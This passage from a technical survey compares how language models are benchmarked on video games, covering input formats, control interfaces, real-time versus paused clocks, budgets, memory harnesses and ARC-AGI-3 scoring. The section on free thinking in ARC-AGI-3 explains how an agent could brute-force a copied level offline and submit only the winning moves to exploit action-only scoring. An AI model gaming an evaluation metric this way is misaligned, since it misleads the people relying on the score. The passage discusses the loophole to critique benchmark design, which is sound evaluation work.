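Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added an image-only condition for five games in which the screenshot contains everything in the text. The largest drop was in the farming game Stardew Valley, where GPT-4o fell from 81.4% to zero, Claude from 53.6% to zero and Gemini from 59.2% to 7.6%. All five models also did worse on Mario, by less than ten points. Some other scores rose, such as Claude's on 2048, which went from 5.3% to 8.4%.

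Giving the models images as well as text had mixed effects. Gemini scored higher with both than with text alone in four of the five games, but most of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. In Ace Attorney, where the text also includes information from outside the current screen, GPT-4o fell from 85.3% to 53.5% when it also received the image. The drop that BALROG found in 2024 still appeared in some models a year later, but it depended heavily on the model and the game. Neither comparison includes models from 2026.

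VideoGameBench gives the model frames from the game instead of text descriptions like Orak's, so the model has to interpret the images itself. Half a second after each action, the harness sends a new frame, along with recent frames and the model's own notes. For the paused versions of PC games, it sends five frames taken a tenth of a second apart, which can show which way something is moving.

In 2025, no model got past the first checkpoint of any game. Some mistakes came from misreading the screen. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. Other mistakes came from acting poorly on what the models had seen correctly. In a Zelda game, every model noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the room but pressed "down" repeatedly without first lining the character up with the door.

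Zhang and colleagues wrote three practice games to test basic control separately from the rest of the game. In the first, the player clicks on ten circles that appear one at a time. In the second, the player drags circles along paths drawn on the screen. In the third, the player uses the arrow keys to steer a tile through ten mazes. Each model could take up to 250 actions per game.

| Practice game | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
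|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 30% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Dragging | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazes | 30% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 60% |

Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit every target, so they could find an object in a picture and give its coordinates. Dragging also requires holding the button and following a path, and only Claude managed it, once. A co-author finished all three games using the same frames and typed commands as the models, so the interface was not broken.

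These results make it hard to tell why a model scores low on VideoGameBench. A model that fails a strategy game played with the mouse may have a poor strategy, or it may be unable to carry out a good one. Orak removes much of this uncertainty by describing the scene and offering commands such as "low punch", but this makes its scores weaker evidence that a model could play the game from the screen.

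### Two interfaces for the same keys

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the controls matter by having the same models play the GameWorld games with either computer-use commands or semantic actions. The computer-use commands include key presses, clicks at given coordinates and drags between two points. The semantic actions differ from game to game. In a shooter, they might include move_forward, look_left and weapon_fire.

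The harness translates both kinds of command into the same seven low-level events: moving the mouse, pressing or releasing a mouse button, pressing or releasing a key, scrolling, and waiting. For some games, it also converts the name of a board cell into screen coordinates, so a model using semantic actions doesn't have to supply them.

Each reply may contain only one command, so a semantic action cannot combine several decisions. For example, the harness would reject `craft_a_workbench` because making a workbench takes several steps. Without this rule, a single semantic action could contain much of the plan.

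Five models played using both interfaces. In the table, progress is the average fraction of the way a model got to each task's target, and success is the fraction of tasks in which it reached the target.

| Model | Progress, computer use (%) | Progress, semantic actions (%) | Success, computer use (%) | Success, semantic actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
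| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6 | 35.4 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 30.8 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8 | 30.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |

These results are for models tested in spring 2026. The interface made little difference to overall progress, and neither was consistently better. When Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with the last two models, the standard deviation of progress was between 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gaps for Seed-1.8 and Claude are about that size, so they are not good evidence that either model performs better with one interface.

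Gemini 3 Flash with semantic actions had the highest score of any model, 41.9%, while a novice human player reached 64.1%. Google's entry with computer use was a different model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which scored 36.1%, so the difference between the two scores cannot be attributed to the interface. The same applies to OpenAI's two entries.

Larger differences appear within genres. With semantic actions, Claude made more progress on puzzles than it did with computer use (51.5% against 43.8%), but less on endless-running games (51.9% against 55.6%). Seed-1.8 did better on platform games with computer use and on simulations with semantic actions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each genre has at most 40 tasks, but real effects in different genres can also cancel out in an overall average.

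The games that were hardest for the models help explain why simpler controls did not raise scores much. With both interfaces, models did poorly on Breakout, Core Ball and Stack, which need good timing but little strategy. In Stack, the player drops a moving block onto a tower. A command for dropping the block saves the model from having to find the right key, but the model still has to time the drop. Progress was also low in games such as Minecraft, where an agent has to coordinate many small tasks over a long period.

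Ouyang and colleagues calculate the invalid-action rate as the share of proposed actions that are invalid. They distinguish replies that contain no usable command, such as a sentence about an approaching obstacle, from commands that the game does not allow.

The rate of invalid replies was below 0.1% for 15 of the 18 combinations of model and interface. The exceptions were UI-TARS-1.5-7B with computer use, at 0.4%, and two models with semantic actions, Qwen3-VL-30B at 2.7% and GLM-4.6V at 8.3%. Most of GLM-4.6V's invalid replies contained no usable command. Qwen3-VL-30B gave almost no invalid replies with computer use, yet its progress was nearly the same with both interfaces. A rate near zero shows only that a model follows the format, because a valid command can still be a bad move, such as a jump into a pit.

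The interface may also affect how useful a record of earlier moves is. Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B a record of zero, one or two previous rounds, including screenshots, reasoning and actions. As the record grew from zero to two rounds, progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with semantic actions but fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with computer use. The researchers suggest that a past command such as jump_right still has a clear meaning several rounds later, whereas a list of keys and coordinates is harder to interpret and may distract the model.

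The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. The 0.6-point gain is about as large as the variation between reruns, while the 1.6-point loss is roughly twice that variation. The test covers only one model and very short memories. Longer records also took more time. With computer use, two rounds of memory increased the average step from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds. The delay doesn't affect play when the game pauses, but it would in real time.

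### Does ARC-AGI-3 test reasoning or perception?

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its games to test reasoning, not perception. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games are turn-based for this reason, and that the small set of actions is meant to keep the difficulty in the game's logic rather than its controls. It is disputed whether the format tests reasoning without also testing perception, because a person and a model can receive the same frame in very different forms. A person sees a picture in up to 16 colors, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers from 0 to 15, one for each cell of a 64 × 64 grid.

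In the public game ls20, the player moves an orange and blue square that measures five by five cells. Moving it up one tile changes 50 cells on the board, the 25 it leaves and the 25 it enters. A person sees one square move. If the harness writes the grid out row by row, each cell comes 64 numbers after the one directly above it, so the model has to piece the square together from five short runs of numbers, find a matching set five rows higher, and conclude that they are the same object.

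Numbers also have advantages, because a program can use them to compare two frames exactly or calculate the shortest route through a maze, which a person cannot do by eye. The agent and the person have the same information but must do different work to use it. This affects the comparison between them because RHAE counts every action, including those an agent takes to discover a wall that a person could see at once.

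The Foundation concludes that models can read the frames well enough to win once they have the right strategy, and that the format is therefore not the obstacle. Its main evidence is a test on a variant of one game, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one made by outside researchers.

The result shows that the format does not make the game impossible. The model may still read the grid poorly without help, since a harness can assist with perception as well as strategy, for instance by letting the model run code that finds shapes. On another game, Opus scored 0.0% with and without the harness, which could reflect poor perception or poor strategy.

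Records of failed games support the Foundation's view more directly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with written solutions, and people checked the findings. The most common failure was recognizing what an action did without working out how it helped to win. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.

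In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, but the same theory failed on the next level. Errors like these look like failures of reasoning, because the model had detected the change on the board. The cause is less clear in other cases, such as when GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for the brick-breaking game Breakout. It could have misread the shapes, or read the board correctly and formed a bad theory about it.

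Banwait (November 2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception matters more than planning. In the central test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with the grid presented in several forms. When it received the grid as integers, it used 200 to 300 actions, repeatedly ran into walls and failed. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given an image instead. A description of the terrain and gauges brought this to 12, and letting the model write search programs brought it to six. The human baseline is about ten actions.

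The difference in results between integer and image input is very large, but it comes from a single trial on one easy level. The results are also given as ranges, which is odd because one trial should produce exact counts. The difference fits well with Gemini's success on the text versions in *DiG-bench*, but neither test covers the more difficult private games.

On a harder level of ls20, Banwait gave the model screenshots with and without a briefing. The model won in six actions with the briefing but ran out of actions without it. The briefing described what was on the screen, but it also explained what the objects did and how the game worked. Because the model no longer had to discover the rules, the test cannot show whether the briefing helped with perception or with reasoning.

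Banwait also built a program that does part of the visual analysis for the model. It groups connected cells of the same color into objects, tracks them from frame to frame, and calculates which places the player can reach and which shapes match after a rotation. It presents these results as facts, then lists guesses about which object is the player or the goal, with one action to test each guess.

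On 23 games that Banwait had not used to develop the program, it reconstructed every grid exactly but identified the player correctly in only 6 of 14 keyboard games, so the caution about its guesses was justified. Code can recover the geometry of a frame but often not the purpose of the objects, which even a player with perfect vision has to learn by acting.

The gains were smaller on full games than in the single-level test. On the 25 public games, Banwait's agent scored 59.4% without the program's briefing and map, and 63.5% with them. Other settings may also have differed, so this four-point gain may not reflect the program's effect alone. On the competition's hidden games, the best score rose from 10.98 to 16.53 with the submission that added the full program, but that submission also changed how the agent stored and discarded information.

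In the public runs, the agent cleared 143 of 183 levels without the briefing that Banwait emphasizes. Perception may still play an important role, because the agent could examine the board with its own Python code.

Banwait attributes most of the remaining losses to "perceptual misinduction", a wrong belief about what an object is or does. The agent restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. But an agent that sees every object correctly and cannot work out the rules would also keep changing its goal. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as perception. Banwait counts mistaking a move counter for decoration as a perceptual error, while the Foundation treats working out what things do as part of the reasoning its games are meant to test.

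## The clock and the budget

The board in an ARC-AGI-3 game stays still until the player acts, so a model can study one frame for as long as its budget allows. Most commercial games keep running while the player thinks. A benchmark's clock and its limits on moves, tokens or money determine how much a player loses by stopping to think. These choices can change a score severalfold or reverse the ranking of two models.

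### Paused and real-time play

Suppose a game draws 60 frames a second and a model takes 6 seconds to answer. In real-time play, 60 × 6 = 360 frames go by between the screenshot and the reply, compared with 15 for a person who reacts in a quarter of a second. If Mario was running towards a pit when the harness took the screenshot, he fell in long before the model's jump arrived. If the harness pauses the game while the model answers, the model misses no frames.

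Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish the time a model takes to reply from the age of its action, which is the time from the observation until the action takes effect. The action's age can be longer than the reply time because a reply may have to wait until the game next accepts a move. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The reply took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake took an extra step down before turning and then hit a deadly decoy.

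Paused play measures the quality of a model's decisions, while real-time play measures whether the whole system makes good enough decisions in time. Real-time scores therefore depend partly on things outside the model, such as the speed of the provider's servers.

Zhang and colleagues ran VideoGameBench both in real time and in a paused version called Lite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48% in real time and 1.6% on Lite, but the difference comes entirely from the averaging. Gemini reached the same checkpoint both times, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, and the real-time average covers ten games while the Lite average covers three. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed that checkpoint in real time and reached it in paused play. This is better evidence that pausing helps, but it is still weak, because each model played only once in each mode and Gemini missed the checkpoint in one of five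 real-time repeats. No model reached a checkpoint in Doom II or Zelda in either mode, so slowness was not the only obstacle.

Park and colleagues found a clearer effect in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides build and command armies at the same time. On the easy level, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had perfect scores in paused play, but only GPT-4o kept its score in real time. On the hard level, all three scored zero in real time. GPT-4o-mini was the fastest model at 19.6 seconds per step, but GPT-4o did better in real time on the easy level despite taking 27.2 seconds per step.

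### One task at several speeds

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the clock's effect by running identical tasks at different speeds. Coding agents built its 100 short games, each with a program that proves it can be solved. In one game, the player enters a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. The harness can slow every timer and animation in a game by the same factor, or freeze the game until the model acts.

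OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its extra-high reasoning setting, solved 9% of the tasks when the games ran at normal speed, 17% when they ran four times slower, and 48% when they ran 16 times slower. The table compares this reasoning setting with the low one.

| Speed of the games | Low effort (% solved) | Extra-high effort (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 9 |
| 64 times slower | 42 | 57 |
| Paused | 58 | 75 |

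The goals and controls stayed the same, so most of Astra's failures at normal speed came from slowness rather than an inability to solve the tasks. Extra reasoning added 17 points when the games paused for the model and one point when they did not, because the keys kept moving while the model thought. But slowness does not explain every failure. When a game runs 64 times slower, a ten-second reply takes about 0.16 seconds of game time, less than a typical human reaction. Astra's success rate was still 18 points lower than in paused play, and Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks are difficult whenever anything is moving.

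Weaker models have problems besides slow reactions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 1% of the real-time tasks and only 2% of a matching set that does not require quick reactions.

When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, it also partly overcame the time pressure by writing scripts that monitored the screen and acted between its replies. On the moving keyboard, a script found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra's score at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. The higher score partly measures skill at programming a player in advance, so it should be listed separately from the scores of models that cannot run code.

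### A clock can reverse a ranking

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to reply, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which chooses from a list of allowed actions instead of writing text. Both received the state of the game as text. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for each reply. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

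Which of the two models plays better depends on how the game is timed, but speed alone was not enough for a high score. GLiClass, another decision model, replied faster than Jev but averaged only 4.42, while the best of the 13 models in real time averaged 16.62.

Real-time results also go out of date when a provider installs faster hardware, even if the model stays the same. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, therefore add a third clock, which charges a model for the tokens it generates instead of the seconds it takes. If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the game advances by

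Δ*t* = *n* / (*B* × *f*) seconds,

where *f* is the number of observations per second of game time and *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two observations. In the main experiments *f* is 1 and *B* is 64, so 64 tokens cost one second.

In Gomoku, a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 12.5 seconds to generate 1,501 tokens for its first move, so the model ran out of time. The token clock, which counts one second for every 64 tokens, would record about 23.5 seconds for the same reply, while a paused clock would record no time at all.

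Tang and colleagues tested six models with all three clocks on 50 tasks (20 games and 30 simulated websites). At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks in paused play, 30% with the token clock and 14% in real time. All six models did better with more reasoning in paused play. With the token clock, going from low to high effort lowered Claude's completion rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. The best reasoning setting for paused play may therefore not be the best one for real time.

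The token clock removes the effect of the servers from the comparison, but it has its own bias. A model gains no advantage from producing tokens quickly, and a token from a small model uses as much game time as one from a large model that needs far more computation. The clock also doesn't work for decision models, which do not report token counts.

### Why GameWorld's real-time scores are higher

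Ouyang and colleagues also built GameWorld-RT, a real-time version of their benchmark, and tested two models on it with both kinds of controls. The table's figures for the paused version are averages of ten runs.

| Model and controls | Seconds per step in real time | Progress in real time (%) | Progress in paused play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, computer use | 6.2 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer use | 2.4 | 33.0 | 30.9 |
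| Qwen3-VL-235B, semantic actions | 6.4 | 34.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, semantic actions | 3.4 | 32.9 | 30.7 |

These models appear to play slightly better when the game does not wait for them, probably because the same budget of 100 actions then covers much more game time. In paused play, 100 actions of 200 to 500 milliseconds each cover 20 to 50 seconds of the game. In real time, at 6.2 seconds per step, they cover about ten minutes. In that time, a character that runs by itself can get further, and the model has more time to restart after a failure, with only its best attempt counted.

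The two columns of progress therefore cannot show how much real-time play reduces a model's progress. Capping game time instead would create the opposite problem. With a limit of 50 seconds, a model that needs 6.2 seconds per step would get eight actions in real time and at least 100 in paused play. The real-time scores are also hard to compare with one another. With computer use, the larger model was slower and so had more than twice as much game time as the smaller one, which may account for its tiny lead.

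### When agents were too fast

Slowness is a recent problem for game-playing agents. The agents that played professionals at StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019 responded in a fraction of a second, and people disputed whether they won through better strategy or superhuman speed.

In StarCraft II, a player who gives orders faster can control more units precisely. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, reports that people make 30 to 300 actions per minute, with professionals often exceeding 500 in bursts. The game advances 22.4 steps a second, so a program that acted at every step would make 1,344 actions a minute. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study based on DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, describes this as unfair to people. Its agents choose how many steps to wait before they next observe and act, and a throttle limits their actions per second.

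An agent's average action rate can hide an unfair advantage, because a short burst of orders may decide a battle. *TStarBot-X* (2020) compares the speed of another StarCraft agent with AlphaStar's. The newer agent was 10% slower on average, but its peak rate was 49% lower. The paper also acknowledges that its agent, like the demonstration version of AlphaStar, had no camera constraint. A human player sees only the part of the map on the screen and must use actions to move the view.

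OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, had reactions closer to a person's. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game runs at 30 frames a second and that the agent acted on every fourth frame. Each of its five heroes therefore took 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. The agent's reaction time was 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a person.

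At every step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values covering everything its team could see, whereas a person has to click on different parts of the map to find the same information. Berner and colleagues do not believe that this biased the comparison significantly. We can't tell from the match whether they are right, because nobody knows how the agent would have done with a human view.

*At Human Speed* (2018) tested how much game-playing agents depend on fast reactions by adding a fixed delay between an agent's choice of action and its effect. Performance fell sharply as the delay grew, both in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and in several Atari games. A new design that used prediction to cope with the delay recovered some of the lost advantage, and its agents could challenge world-class Melee players at human-like reaction speeds.

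Some designers now build human limits into the agent's environment. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), the software delays the agent's observations and actions and enforces a recovery period between actions. Each action must last at least four frames, to match a minimum human input duration of 80 milliseconds.

### Budgets in moves, tokens and money

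Those limits control how fast an agent may act. Most language-model benchmarks instead limit a total, and each kind of limit leaves some other quantity unrestricted.

| Limit on | Example | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | GameWorld: 100 per task | Thinking between actions, in paused play |
| Frames | The original Atari tests: five minutes per episode, or 18,000 frames | Computation between frames |
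| Tokens | VideoGameBench: 1,024 per reply, or 2,048 for Gemini models | The number of replies |
| Money | VideoGameBench: $30 without a new checkpoint | Extra steps for cheaper models |
| Clock time | Human testers in ARC-AGI-3: 30 minutes per game | The number of actions |

A run may end before it reaches the limit in the benchmark's rules. Zhang and colleagues allow an agent 20 times as long as a walkthrough video, or almost 82 hours for Doom II. To save money, they stopped their own runs much sooner. A run ended if the agent spent $30 without reaching a new checkpoint, stayed on the same screen for more than 100 steps, or lost all its lives in a game with several.

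GPT-4o's real-time run on Doom II cost 17 cents, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on Civilization cost $30. Both scored 0%, but the Civilization score is much stronger evidence that more play would not have helped. A dollar cap gives a cheap model more moves than an expensive one, and the number of moves changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

### Free thinking in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as an input that affects the state of the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent do not count as actions. ARC Prize keeps this rule in its current scoring guide.

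The Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, because testing one advanced model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible. An agent that took five times the baseline would earn about 4% for that level, since the RHAE formula squares the ratio. But players must finish the levels in order, and later levels carry more weight. An agent stopped on level 2 cannot score on any later level, so the cap could matter for an agent that learns slowly and then plays well.

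Leaving thinking out of the score is more contentious, because an agent can then try out moves internally without affecting its result. Suppose it has worked out the rules of a level that has four possible moves at each step and a ten-move solution. It can write its own copy of the level, test all 4¹⁰ sequences (about a million), and enter the one that wins. Its score counts only those ten actions, whereas testing one wrong move in the real game and undoing it would add two.

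Counting actions penalises brute force, as the Foundation argues, but only in the game itself. The Foundation's official tests supply no tools, but a model can still work through moves in its reasoning, and a commercial model may use tools on its developer's servers, where the Foundation cannot see them.

The main defence of the rule is that people's thinking isn't counted either. A tester can study the board for five minutes without adding to their action count, and nobody can count the moves they considered and rejected. An agent also cannot copy a game until it knows the rules, and every action it takes to discover them is counted. Since the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game, it makes sense to count only actions.

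Counting only actions makes the comparison uneven, because people and models can do very different amounts of thinking between actions. A person can look only a few moves ahead, and the human testers had a limit of 30 minutes per game, with a median attempt of 7.4 minutes, while models have a limit on actions. The Foundation treats action efficiency as a proxy for data, risk, time and computing power. It works reasonably well for data and risk, because an agent that acts less has seen less of the game and faced fewer dangers. It works poorly for time and computing power, because an agent can often save actions by computing more.

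The Foundation's leaderboard makes up for some of this by plotting each score against the cost of the run, so a reader can spot an agent that reasoned at great length. The million-sequence search would barely show up in the cost, because ordinary code can do it for almost nothing. To detect such a search, a reader would also need a record of the agent's tool calls.

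## The software around the model: memory, tools and prompts

Between moves, the model may call tools, and the harness may look up a map, summarize the game so far or give the model its earlier plan. The people who write the harness choose what the model receives with each request. On ARC-AGI-3, their choices have changed a single model's score by more than 80 points.

### The parts of a harness

Every harness has a *prompt*, the standing instructions to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the benchmark's official prompt, which is close to minimal and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then asks for an exact action and explains that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It does not describe the controls or the scoring, whereas GameWorld's prompt for Mario explains the rules and the keys. A prompt can also contain strategy, and its writer then deserves part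 of the credit for the score.

The *history* is the record of earlier observations and moves. It grows with every move, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. One ARC-AGI-3 frame has 4,096 cells, so a history limited to 175,000 characters holds at most 42 frames, even at one character per cell. Once the history is full, the harness can delete the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Truncation is especially harmful in a game whose first level teaches what the keys do, because later levels depend on that lesson.

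Many models also produce private *reasoning* before they reply, which a harness can either return to the model on the next move or discard. If the harness discards it, the model may see that it moved left three times but not that it was testing whether a wall would open.

*Notes* are text that the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from Astra, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This line records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and which way the player is facing. In another game, Astra noted the coordinates of each control and the order in which to use them.

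Notes that the harness stores in files survive when the context window fills up. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any reusable scripts. The record of rejected ideas is valuable when a benchmark counts actions, because without it the agent may use extra actions to test the same idea again.

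*Perception aids*, such as Orak's lists of coordinates, describe the screen for the model. *Tools* do part of the playing. With a navigation tool, for example, the model names a destination, and a program finds a route around the obstacles and presses the keys.

*Code execution* lets the model write its own tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which has a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs). In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to model the moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

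Some harnesses also have a *supervisor*. NVIDIA uses one in AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a general coding agent it first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. The supervisor looks for long stretches without progress and can direct the main agent to a different strategy. AVO's memory also keeps earlier results and reasoning, so the agent does not have to restart its search.

These parts of the software do different amounts of the playing for the model. Feeding a model's own reasoning back to it gives it only what it has already produced, whereas a navigation tool supplies a skill it may lack. Code execution is harder to classify because the model writes the programs but the computer does the searching.

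### Play with and without a harness

*lmgame-Bench* measured the effect of a whole harness by running models on its games with the harness on and off. The harness turns the screen into text and gives the model a memory of recent play. With the harness on, 86.7% of the game runs beat random play, compared with 40% with it off.

A benchmark is of little use for comparing two models if both do no better than random key presses, which is a good reason to supply some help. But a run that beats random play may still be poor. The overall figures also combine help with seeing and help with remembering, so they don't show how much each problem contributed to the unaided models' failure. And the result describes models from 2025. A model that can read the screen and keep track of its own play has less to gain from software that does these things for it.

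### Pokémon, from map data to the bare screen

In a public playthrough in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red from screenshots. It could update a store of notes, press buttons through a function, and use a navigation tool that walked the character to a chosen spot on the screen. It won three of the eight gym badges, which mark progress through the game, but did not finish.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue a few months later, but with more help. It had pathfinding tools, screen overlays and a map drawn from the emulator's memory. The map made it much less likely to forget where it had been. GPT models that played Pokémon Red later that year also received data from the game's memory, along with a map and written notes.

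These runs therefore do not show which of the three companies' models plays best. Claude had to remember the layout of a cave from its notes and screenshots, while Gemini could look at a map of the parts it had visited. Gemini might still have done better than Claude with identical software.

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a vision-only harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites the run, which an independent channel streamed. In a vision-only run, the model has to recognize walls, doors and characters in the picture instead of receiving them as data. The term refers only to how the model receives the game state, so a vision-only harness can still store notes and summarize earlier play.

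Both the model and the version of the game had changed since 2025, so the run does not measure how much the map data had helped, but it shows that a language model can now complete a long Pokémon game without that data. The run also led OpenAI to ask why Sol could finish FireRed when it had scored only 7.8% on the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

### The official ARC-AGI-3 harness

The ARC Prize Foundation's official test uses a very plain harness that gives every model the same prompt and supplies no tools. The foundation describes the test as having no harness, but the software still has to build each request and determine how much history to include.

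The Foundation keeps it plain to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who prepared the agent for the test. Preparation can include studying the public games, training on thousands of similar games, or hand-picking tools that suit this kind of puzzle. The human testers had no such preparation. They hadn't seen the games before they came to the testing center, and nobody briefed them on strategy.

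The policy also rests on an early experiment. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in view, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were close to all or nothing. With the Duke harness, one of those tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 and 0.0% on BP35. The Foundation concluded that a harness's success on the games it was built for does not carry over to new ones.

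The two examples do not fully support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the researchers worked with, so the Duke harness worked almost perfectly on at least one game outside that set. The experiment shows that the harness's benefit was unreliable, and an average over a few favorable games would have hidden the failures.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the official harness, 0.50% on the semi-private games. Sol reached its 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was too short to try any setting other than high reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3.

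### OpenAI changes two settings

OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and found that the model spent a long time on each action but made little progress. OpenAI attributed much of the problem to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

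Sol therefore had to work the game out again on each turn, from a record that kept losing its earliest entries. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. Its own products keep that reasoning and summarize a conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness to do both and ran Sol on the 25 public games.

Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

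The comparison is better controlled than most tests of a harness, because the model and the games stayed the same and neither setting contains any knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. Sol also used far fewer tokens, apparently because it no longer had to repeat itself, so more thinking cannot explain its higher score. But OpenAI's figures combine the two settings, so they do not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also set the history limit in tokens instead of characters, but this should matter little, since the history is mostly grids in which one character is about one token.

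The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. This is not a fair comparison, because OpenAI used the public games, while official scores come from the harder semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The settings also differed, since Opus 5 played in the official harness without OpenAI's settings.

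François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general settings in an API (the interface through which developers send requests to a model) fair if they had not been made for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

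### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The table gives the score and cost of each run.

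| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

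The usual summary compares the best score from each harness, 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. When both harnesses use the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum, 45 at high and about 80 at low.

The gap is widest at low reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that reasons at length on every turn can reconstruct much of what the harness has discarded. If so, part of the benefit of extra reasoning in the Standard harness comes from recovering that lost information. The Provider Adapter loses little, and the reasoning setting changes its score by only about three points, though scores that close to 100% have little room to rise.

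In the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Testing this would require comparing the replies, and the difference may also be partly luck, since each score comes from a single run.

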